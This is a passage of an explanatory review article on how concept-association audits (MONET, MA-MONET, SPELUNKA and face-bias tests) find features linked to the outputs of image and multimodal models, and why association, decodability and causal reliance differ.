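# What correlational concept-association audits reveal about feature use in black-box multimodal models

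## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Such models search photo collections, describe pictures and answer questions about medical scans. A concept-association audit looks for the visual features that a model's answers depend on. The auditor runs a set of images, called the probe set, through the model under audit, called the target model. A second model, the annotator model, scores the same images for many named concepts, such as "ink marking" or "smiling". The audit then reports which concepts correlate with the target model's outputs or errors.

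A concept can be associated with a model's output for reasons unrelated to how the model computes that output. The concepts an audit reports are therefore sometimes features the model uses, but not always, and the word "uses" is vague enough that readers can easily miss the difference.

### The models, and what an auditor can see of them

The annotator in these audits is usually a dual-encoder model. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) in the same space. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Given a batch of N images and their N texts, training pushes the vectors of the N true pairs together and the vectors of the N² − N wrong pairs apart. Closeness here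 means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an image vector *v* and a text vector *t*:

$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A user can classify an image without further training by writing each candidate class as a text and picking the text with the highest cosine. Developers still build such models. *Clipstral* (2026), for example, describes a 1.2-billion-parameter dual encoder from the company Mistral, whose training images come from a pool of about 7.6 billion pairs.

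The same cosine, taken between an image and the name of a concept, gives a concept score. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), Janizek, Lateef and colleagues score their probe images this way for the 20,000 most common English words plus lists of medical terms. Matching image–text pairs score higher than non-matching ones, but *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that even their similarity stays far below 1. So a score of, say, 0.25 for "ink marking" is informative only when compared with other images' scores for the same words. The wording matters too. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, by writing "A photo of a" before each class name. A bare word can be ambiguous (a crane is a bird or a machine), and one-word texts were rare in the training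 data.

The target is more often a generative multimodal model, which takes images and text and produces text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model, and a connection that lets the language model condition its text on those vectors. The model generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models have gradually converged on feeding the output of a pretrained vision encoder into a pretrained language model. The encoder may come from a dual-encoder model. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) notes that the vision encoders of SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like family, are also used in Gemma and Qwen models. An annotator and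 its target can therefore share a vision encoder, and may fail to detect the same things as a result.

An audit needs the target's answer as a number, *f*. For the question "Is this lesion benign or malignant?", Janizek and colleagues set *f* to the log-probability of the word "malignant", averaged over its tokens. An auditor who sees only the reply text can set *f* to 1 when the reply is "malignant" and 0 otherwise.

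What an auditor can observe depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor designs inputs and analyses outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and gradients (how the output responds to small changes in those numbers). It classes access to token probabilities as "grey-box". Query-only access is slightly broader than black-box access in this sense, because the auditor can read whatever the interface returns, including any probabilities, but still cannot see weights, activations or gradients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the most advanced systems as often limited to a black-box interface, and even that access as dependent on the developer's discretion.

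### Association and causal effect

Let *C* = 1 for images that contain some concept and *C* = 0 for images that don't. The association between the concept and the output is the difference between two averages:

$$E[f \mid C=1] - E[f \mid C=0]$$

The auditor sorts the probe images into two groups and compares the target's mean output on each. The images aren't altered, so the comparison also reflects anything else that tends to occur with the concept.

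Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use a bicycle classifier to illustrate the problem. In their example, cars and bicycles tend to appear in the same street photographs, with a correlation of 0.8. The classifier has nevertheless learned to recognise bicycles from the bicycles themselves, so its output hardly changes if someone edits the cars out.

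An association audit can report an association for a feature the classifier ignores. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs with cars also show a bicycle, as do 10 of 100 photographs without cars, so the correlation between cars and bicycles is 0.8. Suppose also that the classifier outputs 0.95 when there is a bicycle and 0.05 when there is not, whether or not there is a car. Its mean output is 0.86 on the photographs with cars and 0.14 on the others. The audit would report the difference, 0.72, as the association between "car" and "bicycle".

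To get at the classifier itself, Goyal and colleagues replace the sorting with an intervention:

$$E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality and means intervening to set a variable's value. E[*f* | *C*=1] is the mean output on images that already contain a car, while E[*f* | *do*(*C*=1)] is the mean output after a car is put into every image and nothing else is changed. In the example, half of the 200 photographs show a bicycle with or without the added cars, so the mean is 0.50 in both cases and the difference, called the causal concept effect, is zero. Goyal and colleagues use the version without the *do* as a baseline, and they found that the two differed greatly in an experiment with images of coloured bars.

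The association can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. If the classifier is changed so that adding a car to any photograph lowers the output by 0.2, the output is 0.95 for a bicycle alone, 0.75 for a bicycle with a car, 0.25 for neither, and 0.05 for a car alone. The association between cars and the output is still +0.36, because photographs with cars contain bicycles more often, and a bicycle raises the output by 0.7. If every probe image contained a car, the association could not be computed, however much cars affected the output, because there would be no images without cars to compare.

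Confounding occurs when the concept appears together with something else that the model uses. The amount of confounding depends on the probe set. Janizek and colleagues describe a model that detects pneumonia from the cloudy areas in a chest X-ray and ignores the small text marker in the corner. If an auditor tests it with images from a hospital where the marker and pneumonia occur together, the audit will flag the marker, although adding or removing it would not change the model's output. The auditor may have no way to foresee this, since the training data are often not public.

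Reliance is the stricter notion. A target model relies on a feature if its output changes when the auditor changes the feature and holds the rest of the input fixed. Neither this definition nor the formula with the *do* refers to weights or activations, so query-only access is enough in principle. But the auditor needs a second version of each image that differs only in the concept, and producing it is usually the hard part.

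### What the causal quantity leaves open

An effect of 0.3 for "car" depends on both the model and the process that generates the images. Goyal and colleagues define the effect relative to this process, which takes in all of an image's concepts (objects, background, lighting) and outputs pixels. Pasting one stock photograph of a car onto every street can give a different effect from showing each street as it would have looked with a car parked in it. For some concepts, the right edit is not obvious. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier of doctors, Goyal and colleagues suggest replacing each man with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way, which requires deciding that clothes are not part of the concept. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same, which fails when concepts exclude each other.

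*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) provides some data on how much the kind of change matters. Zhang altered images and measured how far a generative model's next-token probabilities shifted. On 200 images with Qwen3-VL-8B, the probabilities stayed almost unchanged in 41.5% of cases when the region the question asked about was blurred, 42.0% when a patch was covered, and 6.0% when the whole image was blurred. The extent of the change mattered much more here than whether it was made by blurring or covering. An auditor who had only blurred whole images would have concluded that the model nearly always responds to the picture, and would have learned little about how it responds to the region the question asked about.

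Janizek and colleagues sensibly hold everything in the prompt fixed except the final image, so each result is also specific to that prompt. A different question, or a few worked examples before it, could change how much weight the model gives the same feature.

Each causal concept effect is the mean difference in a model's output between two versions of an image, taken over a test set. Goyal and colleagues report two of the individual differences for celebrity faces. One classifier had learned to tell women from men on data where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Removing the glasses from a generated copy of one face lowered this classifier's probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. For a second classifier, trained on data with a 60–40 split, the same edit to another face lowered the probability from 0.94 to 0.92. The mean doesn't show these individual differences, so a mean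 near zero could come from a model that ignores the concept, or from one in which the concept raises the output on half the images and lowers it on the other half.

The second possibility is a problem even for more careful definitions. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, say that a classifier uses a quantity if setting it to different values changes the distribution of outputs, which is stricter than comparing means. But suppose that adding a car moves half the images from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other half from 0.7 to 0.3. Every output changes, but the distribution is half 0.3 and half 0.7 both before and after, so the mean stays the same too. Only the differences for individual images show the effect, so they are worth reporting.

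### Four claims that sound alike

With these definitions, "the model uses cars" comes apart into four claims:

- **The concept is in the data.** Some of the images show cars. A person or an annotator model can establish this without running the target model.
- **The concept is decodable.** Someone can predict from the target model's activations whether an image shows a car. The tool for this is a small classifier called a probe (nothing to do with the probe set).
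- **The concept is associated with the output.** The target model's mean output differs between images with and without cars.
- **Changing the concept changes the output.** This is reliance.

People most often mistake decodability for use, perhaps because the evidence comes from inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, classes decodability as correlational because activations can contain leftover information that no later step uses. Su and Zhang prove in two lines that decodable information need not affect the output. Let the internal state consist of two independent numbers, *M* and *Z*, and let the output be the sign of *Z*. A probe can read *M* perfectly, but changing *M* never affects the output. The usual remedy, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes it, is to remove or change the information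 and check whether later computation changes as expected.

In medical imaging, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a model may encode a patient characteristic, but that it remains unclear how to establish whether the model uses it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since compared encoding with use on 230,697 X-rays, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They decoded 24 patient attributes from the vectors that six image models produce. Then they subtracted each attribute's linear trace from the vectors and retrained a simple classifier to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. They measured both decoding and detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patient sex was the easiest attribute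 to decode, at 0.942, yet removing it lowered AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the most of any attribute.

That is good evidence that decodability is a poor guide to what matters for a prediction, but weaker evidence about what the classifiers rely on. Kim and colleagues call their measure associational, because subtracting heart failure also removes whatever looks like it in an X-ray. The subtraction was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still recover sex from the cleaned vectors with a score of 0.97.

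Editing the image gives a more direct test. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich with a third leg, and asked how many legs the animal has. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly on 138 of the ordinary pictures. On the edited versions of those 138, it kept its old answer 131 times. Rewording the question as an instruction to count made little difference (120 of 132). In about half of the cases where the model gave the old count for an edited picture, a probe on one of the middle layers assigned more than 50% probability to the true count. The concept was in the image and often decodable from the activations, but changing it usually didn't change the answer.

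Zhang found a similar split in six models, using 83 images where blurring the relevant region had barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's output. Probes on the models' vision encoders distinguished blurred from clean images with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79, while the top answer token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B's low rate is partly due to the images being chosen for its insensitivity to the blur, but the other five models changed their answer in only 6% to 11% of cases. Zhang's headline gap of more than 0.65 still looks inflated, because it subtracts the rate of changed answers, which has a baseline of zero, from the probe accuracy, which would be 0.5 by chance. An unchanged answer also doesn't always mean that the model ignored the image. Zhou and colleagues point out that in their own blurring tests, enough evidence may survive the blur to justify the same answer.

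An auditor with query-only access could have seen the ostrich answers but not the probe results, because measuring decodability requires activations. The auditor can still test the other three claims, though the work required differs greatly. Scoring a probe set and computing associations for thousands of concepts takes one pass over the images. Testing reliance takes a new, carefully edited set of images for each concept.

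## How do concept-association audits work, and what have they reported?

Some concept-association audits start from a classifier's errors and look for concepts that are common among them. Others start from the images that a search model ranks highest for a query. A third kind compares how closely a model links the faces of different groups of people to a list of words.

### Describing a classifier's errors

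*Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature* (Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, 2024) introduces MONET, a model that annotates skin images. MONET is a version of CLIP trained further on 105,550 skin images with text from medical articles and textbooks. The training took 1 hour and 40 minutes on six graphics processors.

They use MONET to find out which concepts distinguish one set of images from another. They scale every image vector to length 1, average the vectors in each set to get *m*₊ and *m*₋, and multiply the difference by the text vector *t* of each concept *c*:

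$$s(c) = (m_+ - m_-)\cdot t_c$$

Since the text vector also has length 1, *s*(*c*) is the mean cosine between the concept and the images of the first set, minus the same mean for the second set. A positive value for "ulcer" means that, on average, MONET's embeddings of the first set are closer to its embedding of "ulcer" than those of the second set are.

An audit can also compare images grouped by their labels rather than by a model's behaviour. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues first compared 10,091 malignant with 61,151 benign images from the ISIC archive, the largest public collection of skin photographs taken through a dermatologist's magnifier. They tested 56 concepts, including 48 from SkinCon, a list of clinical terms, and others such as ink markings and hair. "Ulcer" and "erosion" were most strongly associated with the malignant images, and "orange sticker" with the benign ones. In the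 University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), Kim attributes the sticker result to dermatologists often using the stickers on children, whose lesions tended to be benign. The audit established that the stickers are associated with the benign label, so a classifier trained on the archive could learn to use them. It couldn't establish that any classifier had, because it involved no target model.

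To audit a classifier, Kim, Gadgil and colleagues apply the same comparison to its errors. They call the procedure MA-MONET, for "model auditing with MONET":

1. Run the classifier on test images with known diagnoses.
2. Sort the images into clusters that look alike, using vectors from a separate, general-purpose image network.
3. Compute the accuracy in each cluster and pick out the clusters below the overall accuracy.
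4. Pair each of these with the most similar-looking cluster whose accuracy is above the overall figure.
5. Compute *s*(*c*) between the two clusters, drop the concepts that MONET hardly finds in the low-accuracy one, and rank the rest.

The auditor compares a low-accuracy cluster of close-up photographs of moles with another cluster of moles. If the comparison were with all the other images, the list would fill up with whatever distinguishes moles from everything else. Pairing similar clusters removes much of this, but two clusters that differ in redness may also differ in lighting or in the age of the patients. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues therefore write that the concepts on the list "can be hypothesized as leading to high error rates".

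### A planted correlation, and what finding it proves

In their preprint, Kim, Gadgil and colleagues tested MA-MONET on classifiers they had deliberately given a weakness. They chose a concept, such as "crust", and trained an image classifier on 500 malignant images with the concept and 500 benign images without it. Then they ran the classifier on test images with the correlation reversed. They did this for five concepts (crust, hyperpigmentation, plaque, erythema and papule) with 20 random draws each, for 100 settings in total. The classifiers' mean AUROC fell from 0.779 on validation images to 0.458 on the reversed ones, so they had clearly learned an association that no longer held.

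The audit succeeded if a planted concept ranked among the top one, two or three concepts listed for any low-accuracy cluster. For comparison, Kim, Gadgil and colleagues repeated the audit on the same clusters with plain CLIP as the annotator.

| Concepts counted on each list | Success with MONET | Success with plain CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.590 | 0.270 |
| Top 2 | 0.800 | 0.520 |
| Top 3 | 0.890 | 0.660 |

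This is good evidence that an annotator trained on skin images does better than one that isn't. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because the audit had many chances to succeed. About 20 of the 40 clusters in each setting had below-average accuracy, and each of those got its own list. The average setting also had two right answers, because planting one concept often brought another with it (when papules went with malignant images, plaques went with benign ones), and Kim, Gadgil and colleagues accepted either.

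By a rough calculation, random guessing could produce success rates close to MONET's. Suppose the audit had ignored the images and drawn one concept at random from SkinCon's 48 for each of 20 lists. If two concepts counted as correct, it would have succeeded in 1 − (46/48)²⁰, or 57%, of settings, compared with MONET's 59%. With three concepts per list, the figure is 93%, compared with MONET's 89%. This calculation probably overstates chance success, since similar clusters get similar lists and so offer fewer independent chances, and plain CLIP scored far below 57%. But the benchmark has no baseline with shuffled lists, so a success rate of 0.890 is little help in deciding how far to trust a concept on a list.

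A more basic limit is that the score records only whether the audit found the correlation planted in each setting, and not what else it listed. An audit that named "crust" and two concepts the classifier ignored would count as a full success. Plaques also counted as a correct answer because they were correlated with the label in the training images, although nobody had checked that the classifier used them. So the benchmark tests whether MA-MONET finds a feature the classifier uses, but not how often it reports one the classifier ignores. Measuring that would require planting a concept that is correlated with the errors but has no effect on the output, and counting how often the audit names it.

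### Redness in Vienna and Barcelona

Kim, Gadgil and colleagues also examined a situation that hospitals face, in which a classifier trained at one site is used at another. They compared malignant with benign images at each of two sites, using 9,873 ISIC images from the Medical University of Vienna and 12,302 from the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona. Redness differed more between the two hospitals than any other concept. It was associated with benign lesions in Vienna and with malignant ones in Barcelona.

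They then trained a classifier on each hospital's images and tested it on the other's. The Vienna classifier's AUROC fell from 0.885 on Vienna images to 0.707 on Barcelona images, and the Barcelona classifier's fell from 0.844 on Barcelona images to 0.741 on Vienna images. MA-MONET labeled several of the low-accuracy clusters with terms for reddish colors. In one cluster, whose terms included "erythema" (redness) and "salmon", the Vienna classifier called 55 of 74 malignant lesions benign. In the Barcelona classifier's worst cluster, whose terms included "pinkish", "erythema" and "red", the classifier called 103 of 197 benign lesions malignant.

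Reliance on redness would produce both kinds of error, and the comparison of the two hospitals' images points to redness without using the classifiers. That makes this the most persuasive finding of the MONET audits, but different cancer rates could also explain the errors. Only 18% of the Vienna images are malignant, against 50% of the Barcelona ones. A classifier trained where cancer is rare tends to label fewer lesions malignant, whatever their colour, so the Vienna classifier would miss cancers in Barcelona and, for the same reason, the Barcelona classifier would raise false alarms in Vienna. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues chose the cut-off between "benign" and "malignant" to balance missed cases against false alarms, which may have removed some of this tendency. The list for the Vienna classifier's worst cluster began with "blue", "black" and "gray", which also counts against the redness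 explanation. Changing the redness of the test images and running the classifiers again would have been a more direct test.

### Other methods that put errors into words

MA-MONET is one of several methods that find and describe groups of errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. Domino uses CLIP's vector space to group images on which a model makes similar mistakes, then retrieves the texts closest to each group. For each class, Jain and colleagues find a direction in the same space along which failures lie. FACTS first amplifies the target model's biases to make the groups easier to find.

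Konforti and colleagues object that all these descriptions come from an auxiliary model that has no part in the target model's decisions. The words may fit the images in a group and still have nothing to do with why the target model got them wrong. Their own method avoids this by auditing only concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions. The auditor can change the prediction for "dark skin", recompute the answer and see how much it changes. This intervention requires such a model and access to its middle layer, and an auditor who can only query somebody else's model has neither.

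*GH-ESD* (2025) examines errors in models that locate objects in images. It treats each description of an error group as a hypothesis, has a vision-language model find the image regions that fit it, and then tests statistically whether the errors are concentrated in those regions. This should weed out descriptions that fit a few images by luck, but a description that passes still shows only an association. The paper also criticises the field's benchmarks for relying on artificial correlations, such as those in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A method can do well on these benchmarks and still struggle with the messier errors of real detectors.

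### Comparing top search results with the whole collection

An audit of errors needs a task with right answers. Image search often has none, since nobody can mark the pictures returned for "good" as correct or incorrect. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, designed an audit for this case. The target is a dual-encoder model used for search, and the auditor supplies a collection of images and a query. The rest is automatic:

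1. A captioning model describes every image. Parent and colleagues mostly used a small one called BLIP.
2. A language model extracts objects and descriptors from the captions, such as "window" or "plaid shirt".
3. A clustering step merges terms that mean the same thing, such as "tv" and "television".
4. The target model ranks the images by their similarity to the query, and the auditor keeps the top *k*.
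5. For each extracted term *e*, the auditor subtracts its share of the whole collection from its share of the top *k*:

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

Parent and colleagues report a term if its 95% confidence interval, from 1,000 random resamplings of the images, excludes zero. They usually also require a shift of at least 5 percentage points. The captioner makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these mistakes don't reverse the sign of Δ.

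SPELUNKA doesn't require the auditor to write a list of concepts, which is an advantage over MONET. But its comparison can flag a feature that the model ignores. If the bicycle classifier from the previous section ranked its 200 street photographs, the 100 with bicycles would come first. Cars appear in 90% of those 100 and in 50% of the whole collection, so SPELUNKA would report "car" with Δ = +0.40.

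In one test, Parent and colleagues used a model called AIMv2 to search for "good" in FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs of faces. Smiling faces made up a larger share of the top results than of the whole collection. When they adjusted the query's vector to be at right angles to the concept "smiling", the surplus of smiling faces disappeared. This is evidence that the model places "good" and "smiling" close together. But because the adjustment changes the query and not the faces, it doesn't show whether the model responds to the smile itself or to something else that it places near the word "smiling". The adjustment also requires access to the model's vectors.

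Another experiment by Parent and colleagues gives much stronger evidence. They converted a random half of a set of television photographs to black and white, then used CLIP to search the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was black and white. If colour made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in a million. Because the conversion was random, the association measures an effect of colour. Large or modern televisions were no more likely to stay in colour than old ones, so colour was not confounded with other features of the televisions. An ordinary SPELUNKA audit uses images as they are, without randomly assigning features such as smiles, so those features may be confounded with others.

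Parent and colleagues' test on Waterbirds is less convincing. They ran the pipeline on its images, got terms such as "water", "ocean" and "trees", and concluded that it had recovered the known correlation between birds and backgrounds. But the terms appear because the captioner mentioned them often, which could happen with any pictures that have these backgrounds, even if the backgrounds weren't correlated with the birds.

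The paper's headline result, a mean AUROC of 0.93, measures how well the reported terms predict which images will rank in the top 5%, not how accurately SPELUNKA identifies biases. For each query, Parent and colleagues took the 16 terms with the largest shifts and computed every image's similarity to them. They trained a classifier on half of the images to predict the top 5% from these 16 similarities, and tested it on the other half. The 0.93 is the mean over six queries in four collections, all with one version of CLIP.

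A high AUROC is not very surprising, because an image's rank and its 16 similarities are all computed from the same image vector. If the terms lie close to the query in CLIP's space, as "ring" or "bracelet" presumably do for the query "jewelry", they will predict the ranking whether or not they are biases. For that query, the AUROC was only 0.56 with two terms but 0.93 with 16. With 16 terms, SPELUNKA did better than the four methods Parent and colleagues adapted for comparison, the best of which reached 0.80 for "jewelry". Comparing SPELUNKA's terms with 16 words chosen at random from the captions would have been more informative.

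### Linking faces to words

Tests for social bias ask a narrower question, namely whether a model links some groups of people more closely than others to words like "criminal" or "nurse". Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, compiled 374 such words, on subjects from appearance to religion, and used them to audit four CLIP models. They put each word into a caption, such as "a photo of a/an [adjective] person", and computed its cosine with the faces in FairFace, which people had labelled by race and gender. For a caption *c* and a group *G*, the association score is

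$$\frac{\text{mean}_{x \in G}\cos(c,x) - \text{mean}_{x \notin G}\cos(c,x)}{\text{sd}_{x}\cos(c,x)}$$

The numerator is the association from the previous section, where the output is the cosine and the concept is group membership. Dividing by the standard deviation over all faces makes the scores comparable between words. Hamidieh and colleagues also retrieved the 100 faces closest to each caption and counted how many belonged to each group.

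In OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, the score for "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces was 1.05, meaning these faces were on average more than a standard deviation closer to the word than the other faces were. More than half of the 100 faces closest to "homemaker" were Indian women, one of 14 groups in a collection balanced by race and gender. A version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias showed the least gender bias of the four models, but also the most racial bias.

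Hamidieh and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because each image contains only a face, these associations should be "exclusively explained by the biases inherent to the model itself". A photograph of a face also has an expression, a camera angle and lighting. FairFace balances race and gender, but it does not balance these features across the groups.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, measured how far changing one attribute of a face moved CLIP's similarity between the image and words for traits such as friendliness. They used synthetic faces so that they could change one attribute while keeping the others the same. Each of 100 starting faces had six versions (Asian, Black and White, as a woman and as a man), and each version had 30 variants in age, smile, lighting and pose, making 18,000 images. Smiling moved the similarity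 more than age did, and lighting moved it about as much as age. If the younger people in a photo collection also smile more, an ordinary audit, which does not control for smiling, will therefore overstate the model's bias towards the young.

The earlier findings aren't necessarily artefacts, because race and gender also affected the judgements in Hausladen and colleagues' controlled images, with the most extreme values for Black women. They also computed six common measures of bias and got similar values on the synthetic faces and on two collections of real photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, so the uncontrolled differences between photographs may not distort the overall measures much. The risk is greater when an auditor attributes the whole difference to one feature, such as age.

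### Does a second dataset settle the matter?

Parent and colleagues also used FairFace and UTKFace to check whether their associations hold up, searching both collections for "person". Fifteen associations were significant in FairFace, had a shift of at least 5 points, and involved a term that also occurred in UTKFace. For 14 of them, the shift had the same sign in UTKFace. They conclude that the associations are biases of the model.

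Chance is very unlikely to explain this agreement. If each shift in UTKFace were equally likely to be positive or negative, 14 or more of the 15 signs would match only about once in 2,000 tries. This calculation treats the associations as independent, which they aren't entirely, since "Asian woman", "Asian man" and "smiling" each appear for two models. The sizes of the shifts agreed less closely. Of the 14 shifts that matched in sign, ten were smaller in UTKFace, and the one for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. Some shrinkage is expected because Parent and colleagues selected associations that were large in FairFace.

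Because the two collections agree, the associations are unlikely to be accidents of one collection, but they could still come from co-occurrences that both share. "Tie", for example, had a shift of about 6 points for AIMv2 in both. People who wear ties in photographs are usually adults, mostly men, and often posing for a formal portrait. If AIMv2 ranks formal portraits higher in a search for "person", ties will be over-represented in the results from FairFace, UTKFace and almost any other collection of everyday photographs, even if the tie itself doesn't affect the ranking. A collection in which children and people on beaches wear ties as often as office workers do would be a better test than a third set of ordinary photographs.

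Parent and colleagues are right in one respect. Smiling faces were over-represented by 12.3 points in AIMv2's results on FairFace and under-represented by 8.7 points in a large CLIP model's results. Both models were given the same photographs and captions, so the difference must come from the models. (This CLIP association is the one that changed sign on UTKFace, to +2.0 points.) Comparing two models on the same images can show that they respond differently to something that goes with smiling, but it can't show that this something is the smile itself.

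Researchers can also compare a model's associations with those in its training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train versions of CLIP. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", they computed how often the word occurred in captions of images showing only women or only men, and compared this with the word's gender association in a CLIP model trained on the data. A straight-line fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, depending on which images they used to measure them. The fit was best for images from LAION-400M itself.

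The associations follow patterns in the model's training data, which is better evidence that they belong to the model than a second face dataset would be. The probe set also matters, since changing only the images moved the explained share by 14 percentage points. The result covers only gender, because Girrbach and colleagues had too few examples to draw a conclusion about race. It also concerns where an association came from, not what triggers it in a new photograph. A model that learned to link "nurse" with women may respond to faces, hair or clothing.

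Researchers have begun to apply such tests to models that produce images or video. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) tests OpenAI's video generator, with CLIP as the annotator. Human annotators counted the men and the people of European descent in videos about occupations and awards, and their counts agreed in direction with the CLIP-based results.

### Why auditors use them anyway

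None of these audits needs the target model's weights. MA-MONET needs the target's answers and the correct answers, so it should also work on a generative multimodal model that replies "benign" or "malignant", although Kim, Gadgil and colleagues tried it only on ordinary image classifiers. SPELUNKA needs only a ranking, as does Hamidieh and colleagues' count of the 100 closest faces. Their association score needs the cosine similarities, which a search service may not reveal.

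The audits also score far more images than people could label by hand. In the comparison of malignant and benign skin images, MONET scored 71,242 images on 56 concepts, which is about four million image-concept pairs. The dermatologists who made SkinCon labelled fewer than 4,000 images by hand. According to *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, auditing data on this scale is usually not feasible because medical datasets lack concept labels.

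This breadth lets the audits find associations that nobody was looking for. Hamidieh and colleagues write that no earlier work had described the link between "homemaker" and Indian women. The reversal of redness between Vienna and Barcelona would have been hard to find with saliency maps, the usual tool for explaining image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the regions that matter most to a prediction, and a red tint isn't confined to a particular region. An auditor who tests reliance by editing images must already have chosen a feature to edit, and without the audit, redness would have been only one of dozens of candidates.

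## Do automatic concept labels measure the concepts they name?

In the audits of the Vienna and Barcelona skin images, "redness" meant a high MONET score for words such as "erythema". An audit that uses such scores inherits the annotator model's errors. If MONET gave high "erythema" scores to any photograph taken in warm light, the audit would associate redness with a classifier's errors whenever the classifier made more errors on photographs taken in warm light.

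### How accurate is a concept score?

MONET's developers compared its scores with the dermatologists' labels in SkinCon, using 1,645 clinical photographs and the 21 concepts with at least 30 positive examples. The mean AUROC was 0.766 for MONET and 0.692 for both plain CLIP and a conventional network trained on the dermatologists' labels. MONET's AUROC was above 0.7 for 19 of the 21 concepts, and CLIP's was above 0.7 for nine.

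For a single concept, the AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. At an AUROC of 0.766, the annotator ranks about 23% of such pairs in the wrong order. These errors matter a lot when the concept is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show an ulcer, and the scores of images with and without ulcers follow normal distributions with equal variance. The 100 images with the highest ulcer scores would include only about 18 of the 50 that show one.

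Annotator error can also change the order of the concepts on an audit's list. MONET's audits rank concepts by the difference between the mean scores of two sets of images. If the score depends only on whether the concept is present, apart from random noise, the expected difference is

$$s(c) = (p_+ - p_-)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of images with the concept in the two sets, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores of images with and without it. With the same normal curves, μ₁ − μ₀ is about 1.8 standard deviations for a concept with an AUROC of 0.9, but only 0.74 for one with 0.7. If the scores of both concepts have the same spread, the easy concept will rank higher when it is 10 points more common in one set (0.18) than the hard concept will when it is 20 points more common (0.15). So a concept can be low on the list because the annotator is bad at detecting it.

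The 0.766 score also covers only part of what MONET's audits depend on. The other 27 SkinCon concepts had too few examples to test, and SkinCon has no labels for the artefact concepts the developers added, such as orange stickers. The test used ordinary clinical photographs, but the audits used magnified images from ISIC.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable between two sets of images. If the annotator scored every image from one hospital 0.05 too high, the AUROC within that hospital would stay the same, but the difference in mean score between the hospitals would be wrong by 0.05. MONET's developers found that its AUROC was similar for light, intermediate and dark skin. This is good evidence that MONET ranks images about equally well within each group, but its scores could still be too high or too low for one group by a constant amount.

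### Why some labelling errors cancel out

SPELUNKA, which compares the top search results with the whole collection, takes its labels from a captioning model. Parent and colleagues prove that a captioner can be quite inaccurate without reversing the direction of an association. For a given term, such as "window", let *p* be the true share of images that show a window. Let α be the true-positive rate, the probability that the captioner mentions a window when there is one, and β the false-positive rate, the probability that it mentions one when there isn't. The expected share of captions that mention a window is

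$$p_{\text{obs}} = \alpha p + \beta(1-p) = \beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

Parent and colleagues use the same α and β for the top *k* images and for the whole collection. When they subtract one share from the other, the lone β cancels:

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

As long as α is greater than β, the expected observed difference has the same sign as the true difference, and is zero when the true difference is zero. With α = 0.90 and β = 0.05, for example, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 17. The proof treats each term separately, so it holds even if the captioner is much worse at some terms than at others.

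This result is about averages. For a finite number of images, Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed difference lies within

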